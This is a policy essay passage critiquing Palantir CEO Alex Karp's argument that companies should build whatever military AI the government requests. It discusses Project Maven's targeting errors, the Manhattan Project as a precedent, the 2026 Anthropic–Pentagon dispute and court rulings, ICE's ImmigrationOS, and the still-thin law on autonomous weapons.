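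Karp's commercial interest does not refute his argument. A vaccine manufacturer profits when people get vaccinated, and may still be right that they should. Santa Clara County did build the Navy's missiles, whatever Karp sells today. But his interest is a good reason to check what he left out. He reports the protest at Microsoft but not its failure, and he concludes that engineers should meet their obligation by building the kind of product his company sells. Palantir has also gained from the loss of common purpose that the book deplores. Karp and Zamiska acknowledge this in a passage quoted by Econlib, where they write that the atomization of American life "left a lane open" for companies like theirs to recruit talented people who wanted more than finance or consulting.

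In his newsletter Unpopular Front, the critic John Ganz describes the technological republic as a "merger or acquisition" of the American government by Silicon Valley, which would put an engineering elite in charge, free from public oversight. His objection would stand even if Karp earned nothing from his proposals.

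## Who decides how military AI is used

In response to the charge that he wants engineers in charge, Karp argues that companies should build what the armed forces ask for, while the government decides when, where and against whom to use it. Engineers would have the same vote as everyone else in choosing that government. Palantir wrote in an April 2026 post, "If a U.S. Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it", and applied the same rule to software.

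The rule is appealing in a democracy because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. But it suits a rifle better than a targeting program, because the Marine holding a rifle chooses what to shoot. With targeting software, somebody has to choose in advance which vehicles count as threats and how high the model's confidence score must be before a vehicle appears on an officer's list. Programmers make or shape many of these choices, so a supplier can influence who gets killed even while following Karp's rule.

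### The state owned the bomb

In the Manhattan Project, too, the people who built the weapon did not decide how it was used. President Truman decided to drop the bomb, and the scientists who objected had no veto. Private companies did much of the work, but the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made the plutonium in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

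The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued this arrangement in peacetime. It put a civilian commission in charge, gave the government ownership of the material used in bombs, banned patents on atomic weapons, and made information about them secret by default. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to let companies build power reactors, but kept weapons under government control.

Karp and Zamiska take the wartime purpose and urgency of that program but leave out the public ownership. Palantir is a listed company that owns its code and sells it to hundreds of customers, and the language models those customers run on it mostly belong to other companies. This gives the state less control than it had over the wartime program. The government could keep a finished bomb for years without needing anything from its builders, but a language model falls behind its rivals within months, so the armed forces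 have to keep going back to a supplier who may want new terms. Secrecy is also harder because the same products go to factories and foreign police forces. And a supplier that profits from each sale has a reason to encourage more of them, whereas DuPont worked for a fee of one dollar.

Karp reasonably replies that the engineers now work in private companies and would not move to a government laboratory. Commercial customers also pay for much of the research. Both points support buying from companies, but they don't settle what the state should own once it has bought.

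### Project Maven at work

Project Maven, which Palantir took on after Google left, shows the division of labor in practice. The system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data and the positions of friendly forces. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles, launchers or buildings of interest, and Palantir's software puts them on one map. The software can then propose a list of targets and suggest which aircraft or guns could reach them. A commander, or an officer acting for one, approves or rejects each strike, usually with advice from intelligence staff and a military lawyer.

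Project Maven, which is meant to shorten the "kill chain" (the steps between identifying a target and attacking it), has grown far beyond the pilot that Google worked on. In May 2025, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion, through 2029. According to DW, Maven supplied data for many airstrikes in the 2026 war against Iran.

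Errors can occur at each stage. The image models can mistake a truck for a launcher. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The models have surely improved since, but bad weather and unfamiliar equipment remain hard for them. The software can also mistakenly link records of two different vehicles, or rank a harmless object too high.

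The final human check catches only some of this. An officer who reviews 100 proposals in an hour has 36 seconds for each. More time does not help if the underlying data are wrong. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers missed the error because the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. No AI was involved, and people approved every step. A faster kill chain leaves less time for someone to notice that an address looks wrong.

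### Anthropic's two exceptions

The hardest test of Karp's rule came in 2026, when Anthropic was willing to work for the Pentagon but tried to keep mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare out of the contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users already ruled out both uses when the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

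That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

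Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that they may one day be critical to national defense. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life.

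The first of these reasons fits Karp's rule fairly well. The company that trains a model knows a lot about how it fails, and can warn of those failures without deciding what the military does. But an engineer's warning normally leaves the customer free to take the risk, and Anthropic wanted a binding term. The second reason is a political judgment about what the law ought to be, which Karp's rule leaves to the government. But his example, a Marine in danger abroad, has little bearing on an agency that wants to search the records of people at home.

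On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The Pentagon's case was about trust. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, says that media reports cited in the litigation identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of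 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) says that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's limits concerned only broad areas of use.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk.

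The first law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The day after Hegseth's formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a potential saboteur. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

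The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of it. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government needs, whatever the motive. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

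The rulings also differ on the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. The supplier of a commercial model has no control over the delivered copy but a great deal over the next one, which is the main difference between such a model and a bomb.

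But that is true of every AI lab, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. When the appeals court heard the case in May, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

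Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

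### A private bomb-maker

Erik Torenberg of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put the case against Anthropic as a parable in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026). In the parable, it is 1945 and the atomic bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed maker of fast food and weapons. Truman wants to buy two bombs. The company agrees, but it will not authorize their use on cities, and it fits them with a switch that disarms them near people. It keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg thinks that anyone who objects to the government controlling such a weapon must explain why someone else deserves the power.

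This is a good challenge to the AI labs, whose leaders often compare their technology to nuclear weapons, but the parable differs from the dispute in two important ways. First, the limits on Claude were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Second, Truman had no other supplier, whereas Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If a government can buy a similar product elsewhere, it does not lose control of its wars when one company refuses a clause.

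Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a narrower argument that avoids these problems. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the business but keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what they have bought. Clear terms agreed in advance would remove much of that uncertainty, while exceptions negotiated by telephone would not.

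Karp reportedly warned in March 2026 that labs which refuse to work with the military invite nationalization. This was not far-fetched after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, though a company under such an order would still have kept its shares and its code. But the warning fits awkwardly with the rest of Karp's position. If AI weapons are the successors of the atomic bomb, the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 points toward state ownership of the targeting software as well as the models. Palantir's willingness to work with the military would not exempt it, since DuPont was also willing to work on the bomb.

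### Palantir's warning about dependence

In a CNBC interview on July 1, Karp attacked the government's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic, asking whether Americans were "really going to outsource the battlefield" to the consensus view in Silicon Valley. Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, also quotes him mocking the labs for claiming their models are so dangerous that they can sell them to America's adversaries but not to the Pentagon. This is unfair to Anthropic, which did sell to the Pentagon. Amodei says it also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

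A day earlier, Palantir had posted nine points on "AI sovereignty", an institution's control over its own data and models. According to one of them, an institution controls its fate by controlling the weights of its models, meaning the numbers that a model acquires during training. Palantir also attacked "tokenmaxxing", the habit of spending as much as possible on AI. The labs sell AI by the token, a small piece of text. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, calls the post "a pitch dressed as a principle".

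The advice is still sound, and the Pentagon's trouble with Anthropic is a good example of the risk. An army that runs an open model on its own servers does not have to negotiate over how it uses the next version of a supplier's model.

The same warning applies in part to Palantir. The company says its customers keep their data and can switch from one language model to another. The Ontology, which links their records, is harder to replace. An army that left Palantir would keep its satellite images but would have to rebuild those links, retrain its staff and reconnect its other systems. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and replacing Maven would probably take much longer.

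Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who suspects Palantir has bet either that Trump's movement will stay powerful or that its software will be too embedded in government systems for a later administration to remove. There is some evidence that customers can leave. DW reports that the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose police contract with Palantir was due to expire in October 2026, invited competitors to bid for the next one. But a state police force can switch suppliers much more easily than the Pentagon can.

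### Immigration enforcement and "technofascism"

Of Palantir's work, its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, stretch Karp's rule furthest beyond his example of the Marine and his rifle. *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system called ImmigrationOS that combines passport records, Social Security files, tax returns and license-plate readings into a profile, which an officer uses to identify whom to find next. Critics object that the system uses the data whether or not they are accurate. An old address is a risk here, as it was in Belgrade, and the person who answers the door may have had no chance to correct it.

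This is close to what Amodei feared when he wrote about assembling scattered records, although ICE's main targets are noncitizens and Anthropic's exception concerned Americans. Palantir can point to the access rules and audit logs built into its products. Those controls help against an officer who breaks the rules, but they do nothing about an unjust policy, because the agency sets the rules that the software enforces.

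The charge of "technofascism" is broader. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted by DW, thought the April post advocated authoritarian American rule over the world, with surveillance companies in charge, and urged Europe to divest from Palantir. This goes too far as a description of the book's proposals. Karp and Zamiska want elected officials to decide on war after public argument. Palantir also won its large Maven contract in 2024 under President Biden, which counts against the idea that its business depends on one political movement. Drezner, who dislikes the post, finds some of its points perfectly inoffensive.

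Mudde's worry applies more strongly to the rifle principle. A company that builds whatever the government asks for relies on elections, courts and Congress to keep the requests acceptable. If those checks fail, the principle gives the company's engineers no reason to stop. Karp could answer that letting unelected executives veto requests is no safeguard either, since their judgment might be no better.

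### What the law requires

A contract for "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law, and there is little law specific to AI weapons. The ordinary laws of war apply to them, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. No global treaty bans autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each strike. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

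After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty might not restrict Maven, as long as an officer approves each strike.

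The Pentagon plans to bring its drone programs together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of November 30 scheduled the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It would then open about a year before the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft.
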